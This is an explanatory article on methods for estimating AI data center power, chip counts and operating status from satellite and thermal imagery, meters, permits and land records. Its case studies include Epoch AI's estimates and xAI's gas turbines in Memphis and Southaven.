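The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. But both are for the towers, and the computers in the building may use far less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Even with a cooling overhead of 1.2, the top of its range for Google, the formula would give about 175 megawatts, more than twice as much.

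Google may have installed spare cooling towers or left room for hotter equipment. For its Omaha estimates, Epoch AI also uses regulatory filings and its knowledge of chips. An analyst who had only the image would probably have greatly overestimated the building's capacity.

### How large the errors are

The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, is one of the best documented AI sites, yet figures for its power capacity differ by up to 37 percent. Epoch AI has six sources. Some report the power directly, and others are estimates from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

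Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, this means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had a different figure to compare against, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on these same comparisons, so the errors at a new site could well be larger. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

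The worst known mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to units that were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove heat without evaporating water. The result was 1.5 gigawatts, and the analysts could tell something was wrong because that was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same mistake had produced an estimate only 50 percent too high, they might have added it to the database.

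A substation can provide a second estimate. At xAI's first Memphis site, the local utility had published a satellite image labeling one planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists found another of about the same size in a later image and inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts. This matched the additional 150 megawatts the utility had announced for the site. Epoch AI's estimates from the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. The substation gave the more accurate estimate, but only because the utility had already labeled a similar one.

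Land area is one of the easier things to measure about a site. Epoch AI measured the campuses at Memphis, Abilene and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana using free Sentinel-2 images, with help from photographs and blueprints. But a company may buy far more land than it needs at first, so area is a better guide to its plans than to its present capacity.

### From megawatts to chips

People who worry about AI usually want to know how much computing a site can do, and power is an imperfect guide to that. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips with a third formula:

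chip quantity = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything else that uses power in and around the servers, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. At that factor, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts each would hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip did the work of two H100s, the site would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

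An image doesn't show what type of chip a building holds. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips each owner has acquired, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The assumed type can greatly change the estimate of a site's computing capacity. In Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha, three buildings with 79 megawatts each hold about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, because the later buildings have newer chips. That is about 5,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts of IT power in the first building and 14,000 in the third. The rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts is therefore only approximate, and it will overstate the power needs of sites with newer chips.

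Images also helped date construction at the same site. Google began clearing land in November 2021, and Epoch AI judged the first building operational in April 2024, six months after the roof was complete. In October 2025 an image of the third building showed all its backup generators in place but fans on only two cooling towers. By May 2026 the building looked almost finished, and Epoch AI estimated that it opened at the end of June. Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building, mainly because Google has cleared enough land for them.

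### How much of the world the database covers

By late 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. In November 2025, the database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. The latest estimate is 46 percent.

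The interval around that figure is wide, so sites outside the database could account for anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds of capacity.

Most of these missing sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI mainly includes data centers that opened in 2024 or later, prioritizes the largest, and has looked hardest in the United States.

### Checking announcements at Ajman

Analysts can also use images to check what a builder tells the public. The Federation of American Scientists compared free images of Khazna's Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates with the company's announcements. Khazna announced the project in October 2024, saying that it had broken ground and planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. The claim about breaking ground was accurate, since a Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth,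 which later proved to be the start of a road.

The next announcement was less reliable. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. The steel framing was nearing completion only around August 22. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, the announcement was about four months early.

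Khazna had also promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the roof was still under construction in mid-November. In April 2025 Khazna had moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

Khazna was advertising its project, so it had a reason to exaggerate its progress. The same comparison would also work for a builder with something to hide, who would be more likely to understate progress. But the comparison requires a known site and a public claim to check, and a covert project may have neither.

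### What images cannot show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main point was that the number of chips, their type and the power consumption are hard to determine from an image.

The Federation replies that images can still provide independent evidence of construction progress and visible equipment, and a broad estimate of capacity. It concedes that the images do not show the chips. It also doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may look too generic.

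Heim and Pilz seem to be right about the chips. Epoch AI can estimate their number only by adding information about who bought what, and its figures for Omaha show how much the estimate depends on that information. Epoch AI's results for power capacity are better than Heim and Pilz's argument would suggest. Actual consumption is harder to estimate, because a data center typically uses 60 to 80 percent of its capacity on average, and counting cooling units does not show how heavily they are being used.

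A 40 percent error in a site's estimated size is tolerable for someone checking whether a promised gigawatt campus exists, or whether a supposed warehouse is really a 100-megawatt data center. But it would be far too large for an inspector enforcing a limit of 100,000 chips per site.

### Measuring stockpiles

A stockpile may need no cooling or power, so an analyst usually has to measure the goods themselves. Crude oil in large tanks is the best-known case where this is possible from space. Many of these tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, so when the tank is partly empty, the wall stands above the roof and casts a shadow on it.

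Energy Risk's *Data and analytics house of the year, Asia* describes how Orbital Insight, a satellite data company, uses these shadows. The shadow outside the tank gives its size, and the shadow inside gives the amount of oil, with a bigger shadow meaning less oil. Write H for the height of the wall, h for the height of the floating roof and a for the angle of the sun above the horizon. Then:

- outer shadow = H / tan a
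- inner shadow = (H − h) / tan a
- fill = h / H = 1 − inner shadow / outer shadow

The sun's angle cancels out, so the analyst needs only the ratio of the two shadows.

A tank 80 meters across and 20 meters tall has a full volume of π × 40² × 20, or about 100,500 cubic meters. If the inner shadow is 0.35 times as long as the outer one, the tank is 65 percent full and holds about 65,000 cubic meters, or roughly 410,000 barrels. The true figure will differ a little, partly because legs keep the roof from sinking all the way to the floor.

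The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on image resolution. With the sun at 45 degrees, the outer shadow of this tank is 20 meters long and the inner one 7 meters. If the analyst misplaces the edge of the inner shadow by one pixel in a half-meter image, the estimate changes by 2.5 percent of the tank's capacity, or about 2,500 cubic meters. With 3-meter pixels, a one-pixel error changes it by 15 percent.

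A high sun shortens the shadows and increases the errors, while a low sun can cast a tank's shadow onto its neighbors. The patent *Oil tank farm storage monitoring* gives an acceptable sun elevation of about 30 to 70 degrees. At 70 degrees, the 20-meter tank casts an outer shadow only 7 meters long. The patent's method predicts the shadow's shape at different fill levels and picks the level that best matches the image, so it can also handle images taken at an angle.

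Radar images can also show how full a floating-roof tank is, because the positions of the rim and roof in the image depend on their heights. An image from any sensor shows the level only on the day it was taken, so an investigator who wants to know whether a country is building up its reserves has to measure many tanks repeatedly.

The method does not work for most other stockpiles. ICEYE, which operates radar satellites, says sensors cannot see through walls or roofs, so only above-ground tanks with external floating roofs can be measured this way. That rules out tanks with fixed roofs and oil in underground caverns, where the United States keeps its strategic reserve. An analyst can estimate the volume of an open heap of coal or ore from its height and area. But for ammunition in a bunker or machine parts in a warehouse, the size of the building gives only an upper limit, and the building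 may be empty.

AI chips are among the hardest goods to measure this way. They take up little space, and in storage they need no cooling equipment for an analyst to count. The available estimates come from sales and production figures. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

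## Checking whether a plant is running

A finished building may stand idle for months while its owner waits for chips, fuel or a grid connection. Ordinary photographs rarely show whether it is running. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a data center is built, parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity, and they show little except that staff are probably there. Investigators therefore look for heat, exhaust and electricity use.

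### Heat

Thermal cameras record emitted heat, so they work in the dark. Most of the instruments below measure heat, but the last three measure light or exhaust gas.

| Source | Resolution | Time between images | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal sensor | 100 m | 8 days for the pair | A large plant much warmer than its surroundings |
| HotSat-1 (2023) | 3.5 m | Failed after about six months | A single warm building or cooling unit |
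| Thermal camera on a light aircraft | Roughly 0.2 to 0.5 m | Whenever someone pays for a flight | Counting hot exhaust stacks |
| Thermal camera on a drone | Roughly 0.1 m | Whenever a pilot can get close | One stack at a time |
| VIIRS night lights | About 750 m | 1 day | A lit site in a dark area, gas flares |
| TROPOMI nitrogen dioxide | 3.5 × 5.5 km | 1 day | Cities and large power plants |
| TEMPO nitrogen dioxide (North America) | About 2 × 5 km | 1 hour in daylight | The same, with changes during the day |

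Suppose the cooling equipment at a data center covers 2,000 square meters and is 15 degrees Celsius warmer than the ground around it. A Landsat thermal pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so the equipment raises the pixel's average temperature by only about 3 degrees (15 × 2,000 / 10,000). On a sunny day, a dark roof can be 20 degrees hotter than the grass beside it even with nothing running inside. At 3.5-meter resolution, the same equipment fills about 160 pixels, and an analyst can compare it with the roof next to it.

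Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes HotSat-1 as the first commercial satellite to offer high-resolution thermal images. Analysts and students at Stanford compared thermal images with ordinary ones and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. Thermal imaging suits long-dormant reactors unusually well because little else would warm them.

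A warm cooling unit or exhaust stack shows that the equipment was giving off heat when the image was taken, but a short test could look the same as daily operation. Sunlight can also warm idle equipment, so night images are more reliable.

A cold reading is weaker evidence that a plant is idle than a warm reading is that it is running. Clouds block satellite thermal cameras, and shiny metal can look colder than it is because it reflects the sky. Evaporative cooling towers carry off much of their heat in water vapor, so their surfaces may be only slightly warmer than the air. The machine may also have been off just that day.

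### Light and exhaust

Night lights show that a site has power and its lamps are on, but this is also true when construction crews work at night. A data center with a few dozen employees may need no more outdoor lighting than a warehouse, and a VIIRS pixel would also include light from neighboring sites. Night lights are therefore more useful for detecting gas flares, or a whole industrial district that has gone dark, than for checking one building.

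Nitrogen dioxide is better evidence of burning fuel. Hot flames combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and satellites estimate the amount of the gas below them from the sunlight it absorbs. But a data center that takes all its power from the grid produces almost none on site, except when it tests its backup generators.

Nitrogen oxides from even a large gas plant can be hard to distinguish from a city's. The plaintiffs in the xAI lawsuit described below calculated that 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 49 grams a second. In a wind of 5 meters a second, a plume 4 kilometers wide would contain about 2.5 milligrams above each square meter of ground (49 / (5 × 4,000) = 0.00245 grams). The air over a medium-sized American city often contains a similar amount, mostly from traffic.

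In Memphis, a study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 percent after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. The rise is consistent with xAI's turbines running, but it is weak evidence that they caused it, because the gas lasts longer in winter and the area also has an airport, a chemical plant and another gas-fired power plant. Thermal images of the turbines were far more useful.

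### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. The site is now called Colossus 1. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), reports that local officials had already negotiated privately with the company for months. SELC's lawyers represent xAI's opponents, and its account is one-sided, but it gives detailed dates.

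The announcement didn't specify how the site would get its power. xAI began installing gas turbines soon afterward, and residents noticed them. On August 1, SELC asked the county health department for any permits for the site, and the department found none. Later that month, SELC wrote to the department on behalf of three community and environmental groups, urging it to investigate. xAI applied for an air permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

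SELC then worked with SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for environmental organizations, to photograph the site from the air. The pictures showed 35 turbines. SELC dates the pictures to April 9, 2025, while the Federation of American Scientists dates one of them to March 31. The Federation also treats 15 of the turbines as permitted by then, but the county did not approve the permit for those turbines until July.

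Days after the pictures came out, Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so SELC and SouthWings went back with a thermal camera. Thermal imaging works well on turbines because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air and leaves through exposed stacks. The images, dated April 24, showed more than 30 turbines running, which contradicted the mayor's claim as of that day. They could not show how much power each turbine was producing or how many hours it had run since the previous summer.

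xAI's defense was that it needed no permit because the turbines had been there for less than 12 months, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. The county health department also took the view that temporary turbines could run without one.

On June 17, 2025, SELC gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines, and on July 2 the county approved a permit for 15. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12 turbines on the site.

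### A second plant in Southaven

xAI had announced a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, in March 2025. In May the local utility disclosed that it had discussed supplying up to 1.1 gigawatts to the site but had received no final request. In July an xAI manager said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. A project that large with no grid request needs another source of power, so a careful reader of the local news could have guessed that more turbines were coming.

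They came to Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile south of the data center, across the state line. An xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant site there in July 2025. The state regulator knew of the plan from the start. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) reconstructs the exchange from emails its lawyers obtained through public records requests.

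On July 25, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it would use portable turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later the department agreed that the turbines were exempt, provided each stayed on its trailer and was removed within 12 months, and urged xAI to limit the pollution. Installation began on August 1. According to the NAACP, neither the company nor the department told the public.

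On October 31 a SouthWings flight photographed 18 turbines. A thermal camera on the same flight showed at least nine operating, and the shapes of the hot stacks identified their types. A few days later, xAI's consultant told the state that all seven of the smaller turbines and all ten of one larger type were operating. The thermal count was therefore probably about half the number in regular use, because a single thermal survey misses any turbines that are off when the plane passes.

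Neighbors began complaining about noise in November, the first public indication, according to SELC, that turbines were running in Southaven. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney describes black fabric around the fence and a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle. The fabric blocks the view from the road but doesn't affect noise or overhead images.

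xAI had 27 turbines on the site by early January 2026. On January 9 the EPA revised its emission standard for turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the news organization Floodlight filmed the plant with a thermal camera on a drone. The footage, which appears in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, showed turbines still operating. The date was important here, because earlier images could not show whether xAI had shut them down after the EPA's statement.

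The NAACP sent its notice in February and sued on April 14, represented by SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law group. Its complaint concerned 27 turbines able to generate at least 495 megawatts. By May 6, when it asked the court to stop the turbines immediately, it counted 33.

Both numbers were out of date. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists each turbine's arrival date. By those dates, 37 were on the site when the NAACP sued and 54 when it asked for the emergency order. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) described emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, obtained by Reuters, that gave a total of 59. The company had acknowledged 27 in January.

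The number of turbines peaked at 69 on July 15, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Nine of them, totaling 270 megawatts, arrived in a single week. Images taken every month or two are too infrequent to track equipment that arrives on trailers.

### The dispute over permits

xAI argues that the turbines are mobile, that it relied on the state's written view, and that the NAACP has no right to sue. It also argues that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The plaintiffs reply that a state agency can't exempt a large source of pollution from federal law.

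Mississippi has stood by its exemption. In the July 30 order, the state and MZX agreed that the turbines had not broken the state's permitting rules. The order also lets 13 of them run past their original 12 months, until December 31 at the latest, because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. The state reasoned that these turbines' pollution controls can meet the permanent plant's limits, according to the manufacturer's specifications. MZX must test their emissions and cannot add more mobile turbines.

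The federal government has also taken xAI's side, despite the EPA's statement in January. The Department of Justice argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. It also argued that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, so a private group can't pursue such a case over the government's objection.

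Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to let it end the suit. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal. In *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Stan (2026) reports that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this did not bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. The ruling does not decide whether xAI is liable.

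xAI had removed 11 of the site's 69 turbines by August 31 (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The state's schedule allows the other 58 to run until mid-December and 42 of them to continue into 2027. The company has promised to remove them all by July 2027 and replace them with 41 permanent turbines, which the state approved in March 2026.

Secrecy about the wider project has continued. In November, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) described unanswered requests to the company, eight city officials and the state regulator to confirm a previously unreported data center. Musk then mentioned the project on X.

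### From detection to response

| Step | Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | From June 2024 | 18 turbines in August 2025, 27 by January 6, 2026, 69 by July 15 |
| Noticed | Residents report turbines by August 1, 2024 | Neighbors complain of noise in November 2025 |
| Documented | 35 counted from the air and more than 30 found running, April 2025 | 18 counted and at least 9 found running, October 31, 2025 |
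| Acted upon | Notice of a lawsuit on June 17, 2025, then removal; permit for 15 on July 2 | Lawsuit on April 14, 2026; state order on July 30; 11 turbines gone by August 31 |

In Memphis, residents noticed the turbines within two months of the announcement, but nobody published a count for about eight more months. The company then removed the extra machines soon after the legal notice. Southaven's turbines were on camera within three months of the first delivery, most likely because the same lawyers and pilots now knew what to look for. The first removals came ten months after those pictures, and in that time the plant nearly quadrupled in size.

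Even those removals may have had little to do with the detection. The 11 turbines were the ones that reached their 12-month limit in August, and the state had set that limit before the first turbine arrived.

More frequent or sharper images would have corrected the plaintiffs' count, but they probably would not have shortened the delay by much. The regulator already knew about the turbines and considered them legal. The images were useful to outsiders who needed evidence for court.

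### What an electricity meter would add

An electricity meter keeps a continuous record of a plant's power use, unlike a thermal image, which captures a single moment. Utilities commonly log a large customer's use every 15 minutes. Those readings would show when a data center started up, how much of its capacity it was using and whether it ran through the night. A published total, such as the Memphis utility's 150 megawatts for Colossus 1, shows the scale of the supply but not how use varied from hour to hour. Utilities normally keep detailed readings confidential, so an outsider would need help from a regulator, a court or an employee.

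A grid meter would also miss electricity that a company generates itself. At Southaven, the gas supply would be more informative. Running 495 megawatts of turbines at full power takes roughly 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a pipeline company would almost certainly notice that much demand.

Meter readings are less helpful for identifying a small site. A site with a steady load of 10 megawatts uses 240 megawatt-hours a day, as much as about 8,000 American homes. Because the load does not fall at night, an investigator can rule out an office park or a factory with one shift. But an air-separation plant, a chlorine works, a paper mill or a bitcoin mine may run just as steadily. If several businesses share a connection, the meter records only their total.

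A data center's electricity meter doesn't show what its computers are doing. Training a large AI model can make power use jump up and down within seconds, as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. A 15-minute average hides those swings, and operators often smooth them out to protect their equipment and the grid, so the readings could look the same as those from ordinary cloud computing.

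## Permits, land records and grid filings

Public records can reveal a project years before there is anything to photograph, and they often contain the builder's own figures for land, money and equipment. They can also reveal what officials knew. At Southaven, lawyers learned from public records requests that the state had known about xAI's turbines before the first one arrived, which they could not have learned from images. To find the relevant records, an investigator has to know which office holds the file and what name the project uses there.

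### The records in order

The times below are approximate and assume an American data center of about 100 megawatts.

| Record | Where to find it | What it can reveal | Time before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land sale | County recorder and assessor | Buyer's name, acreage, sometimes the price | 2 to 4 years |
| Zoning case | City or county planning office | Site plan, building heights, noise and traffic studies | 1.5 to 3 years |
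| Tax abatement | City council, county board or state development agency | Promised investment, jobs and deadlines | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Grid request | Utility or grid operator, later the state utility commission | Power demand, route of new lines | 2 to 4 years |
| Air permit | State environmental agency or local air district | Number, type and output of generators or turbines | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
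| Water permit | State agency or water district | Drainage, water use, discharges | 1 to 2.5 years |
| Building permit | City or county building department | Floor area, contractor, drawings | 1 to 2 years |

A deed names the buyer and describes the land, and the county assessor links it to a parcel on a map. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists parcel maps from three Virginia counties among the records behind a public data center tracker. The buyer is usually a shell company whose owner has to be identified separately, so the pattern of sales can be more useful than the name. If several new companies with the same mailing address buy adjoining farms within a few months, someone is probably assembling a large site, though it could be for a warehouse park.

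Farmland usually needs rezoning before anyone can build a data center on it. Rezoning normally requires a public hearing, a newspaper notice and letters to the neighbors. But where the zoning already allows data centers, there may be no hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, approved many without a hearing until its board changed the rules in March 2025.

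A tax abatement also needs a vote, and the agreement often lists a minimum investment and a number of permanent jobs. A $1 billion project with 50 permanent jobs is not a car factory, which would need far more workers. The investment also gives a rough idea of size. Epoch AI, which has used the abatement agreement for a Texas data center called Goodnight, assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. Agreements do not always make clear whether the promised investment includes the servers and networks. At Epoch's rates, $1.2 billion would mean about 32 megawatts if it does and about 100 megawatts if it does not.

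The request for grid power may be the most informative early document, but it is usually confidential. Power plants waiting for a grid connection are listed in public queues, but Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that data centers have no such queue to download. Outsiders more often see a later step, when the utility asks the state utility commission to approve a new line or substation. That filing includes a map and the utility's argument for why the project is necessary, even if the utility withholds the customer's name.

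Investigators use air permits more than any other record. New Source Review, the process for approving new sources of air pollution, often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). Simpler permits for "minor" sources are usually quicker. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that at least 38 data centers in Texas had received minor permits since 2024.

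Water permits can help check the power estimate. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries off about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that sheds 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation loses about 42 kilograms of water a second, or roughly 950,000 gallons a day. A request for a million gallons of cooling water a day therefore suggests a site of about 100 megawatts. A small request does not rule out a site that large, because many new data centers circulate the same coolant in a closed loop and evaporate very little water.

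The building permit comes last and has the most detail, sometimes including electrical drawings. By then the builder has usually chosen a contractor and may already be clearing the land.

### Estimating power from an air permit

Almost every data center has diesel generators, and the regulator needs to know their number and size to work out how much they will pollute. Multiplying the two gives a first estimate of the site's power:

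site power ≈ number of generators × rated output of each

Techstrong's *Follow the Lobby Money Part Three* (2026) describes a proposed campus in Archbald, Pennsylvania, a borough of about 7,000 people, with 14 buildings and as many as 574 generators of 3 megawatts each. The generators would total up to 1,722 megawatts, or 123 megawatts per building. An issued permit might allow fewer buildings or generators.

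Some of the generators will be spares. If one in six is a spare (an assumption, since practice varies), the rest can supply 1,435 megawatts. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves about 1,025 megawatts for the computers.

Data centers will use less power than the generator capacity in their permits. Insider reviewed permits and found 102 Amazon data centers operating, under construction or planned in northern Virginia, with more than 4.6 gigawatts of generator capacity. It reported that data centers generally use at least 60 percent of what their generators can produce. At 60 percent, the Amazon sites would draw about 2.8 gigawatts.

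For the biggest AI sites, the method can instead underestimate peak power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity at these sites is increasingly far below peak power, and that their owners may accept losing some computing during a power cut. The permits for Stargate in Abilene, Texas, cover 62 diesel generators. At 3 megawatts each (again an assumption), they would supply 186 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a single building needs 147 megawatts, and eight are planned. The permits also cover ten gas turbines, which may run continuously, although the developer, Crusoe, told Floodlight that they are only for backup. An analyst who adds up every machine in the file without establishing how the turbines will be used could be wrong by hundreds of megawatts.

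Permits can also be misread in more ordinary ways. They may state an engine's output in horsepower rather than megawatts (4,000 horsepower is about 3 megawatts). A large campus may have several permits under different company names, so one file shows only part of it. Another file may cover ten years of plans, only half of which the owner will build. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, which older paperwork would not have shown.

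Public records sometimes omit generator data. Google asked Oregon's environmental regulator to withhold the list of generators at its data centers in The Dalles as a trade secret, and the regulator agreed. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) notes that Amazon did not object to publishing the same information. Without such a list, cooling equipment is a better guide to size, since its fans are visible in satellite images.

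The method also works less well for small sites, because a 10-megawatt data center needs only four or five generators of this size, and a large hospital might have as many.

### Two national counts

In 2025 Business Insider tried to count US data centers using the air permits for their backup generators. Its reporters requested the permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC, and used them to work out where each site was, who owned it and how much power it might use. They counted 1,240 data centers built or approved by the end of 2024, about four times as many as in 2010.

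Business Insider (2026) updated the count the following June with another year of permits. A summary by Goargula AI News (2026) gives 176 new permits in 34 states during 2025, the most in any year of the data. If every permitted data center opened, together they would use 224.3 to 358.8 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant load of 26 to 41 gigawatts. The range is wide because permits don't show how heavily the computers will be used. Amazon and QTS, a data center developer, disputed the method.

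Cleanview, an energy data company, looked for planned projects. Three people spent most of a summer on the first version. They read hundreds of environmental files from states such as Virginia, Texas and California, then looked up each developer they found. Developers looking for tenants tend to boast about their projects, so one project in a permit file could lead to 20 more on the developer's website. Investor presentations often gave the exact capacity and the date of each phase. Local news stories about zoning hearings turned up other projects nearby.

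The result was a list of more than 500 planned data centers. AIgazine's *US Data Center Boom Reaches 125 GW Amid AI Expansion* puts their combined capacity at about 125 gigawatts, an average of 250 megawatts each. Many will never open, so the list is a poor measure of what exists. Two later counts give some idea of the gap. Business Insider found at least 20 permits issued through 2025 for power plants meant to serve data centers, while Cleanview, according to the Texas Tribune, found nearly 60 data centers with plans for their own gas plants.

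Permits come later than plans but are more reliable. They are also useful for detecting covert projects because the builder can't easily leave out the equipment. An air permit filed under a false name will still list the actual generators, unless the builder is willing to break the law.

### Code names and confidentiality agreements

Secrecy delays discovery mostly by making records hard to search for. The deed names a shell company, the council agenda uses a code name, and local officials have signed an NDA that stops them from disclosing the connection. Someone who searches the county's website for "Meta" or "data center" finds nothing. Cleanview cites Wildcat LLC as one name Meta has operated behind. It also found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database under the name Longhorn Data Center.

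A builder that signs an NDA with a town must still apply for an air permit, usually to a different office. Cleanview could therefore find Longhorn by searching permit applications for data center equipment, whatever the owner called the site. But the application may come too late, after a council has rezoned the land and granted the tax break.

Nondisclosure agreements with local governments are common. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had one, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. In Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026), they covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew of the plans more than a year before the public did. Virginia and Wisconsin may not be typical of the whole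 country.

Developers have ordinary reasons for wanting nondisclosure agreements. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. A company comparing several towns does not want the towns or rival developers to know which properties it is considering. It may also want to protect its tenants' names, its financing and its designs. McDonald added that once construction workers arrive, they "tell the whole town", which makes the project "the worst kept secret ever", but the vote on the project is usually over by then.

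Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. Saxena notes that the promises don't always cover partners and contractors, and that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

### Attempts to ban the agreements

Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against these NDAs, but by late August 2026 only Delaware's had passed a legislature (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). The state House voted 37 to 3 for the bill on June 24 (LegiScan, 2026, *DE SB312*). It bars state agencies, counties and towns from signing NDAs that keep information about large data centers from the public. The bill defines "large" as 100 megawatts or more, so it would not cover a 50-megawatt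 site (Delaware General Assembly, 2026, *Senate Bill 312*).

Elsewhere, business groups have generally won. A Minnesota House committee rejected a ban after the state chamber of commerce testified, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*. North Dakota's Senate voted one down 32 to 15 in September. Its sponsor, Tim Mathern, said NDAs could hide a project's existence, location and size, and the developer's identity. Erickson (2026), in *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls*, also quotes an opponent, Jerry Klein, who said the wording was so broad that it could cover a hospital's IT room. The wording does seem too broad, but a threshold like Delaware's would fix that.

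Florida legislators removed a ban on NDAs from the state's data center bill under pressure from business, the Miami Herald reported. State law already let a company keep its plans out of the public record for 12 months and then ask for 12 more. But the new law ends the 12-month extension for data centers, Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 Revisions to Regulations of Large Scale Data Centers* explains. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) notes that companies can still keep their plans confidential for a year. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, 17 months passed between the NDA and public disclosure. A similar limit there might have brought the news forward by about five months if someone had asked for the records.

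Under a Pima County, Arizona, policy described by the AI Now Institute, all NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose the details. This is more useful to residents who want to influence the outcome than a fixed period of secrecy, which could end after the vote.

### Checking records against images

Records describe what a builder has promised or received permission to do, and images show what is on the ground. Epoch AI uses both to study Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, where the company has mixed tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of the cooling equipment. None of these sources alone would have covered the whole site.

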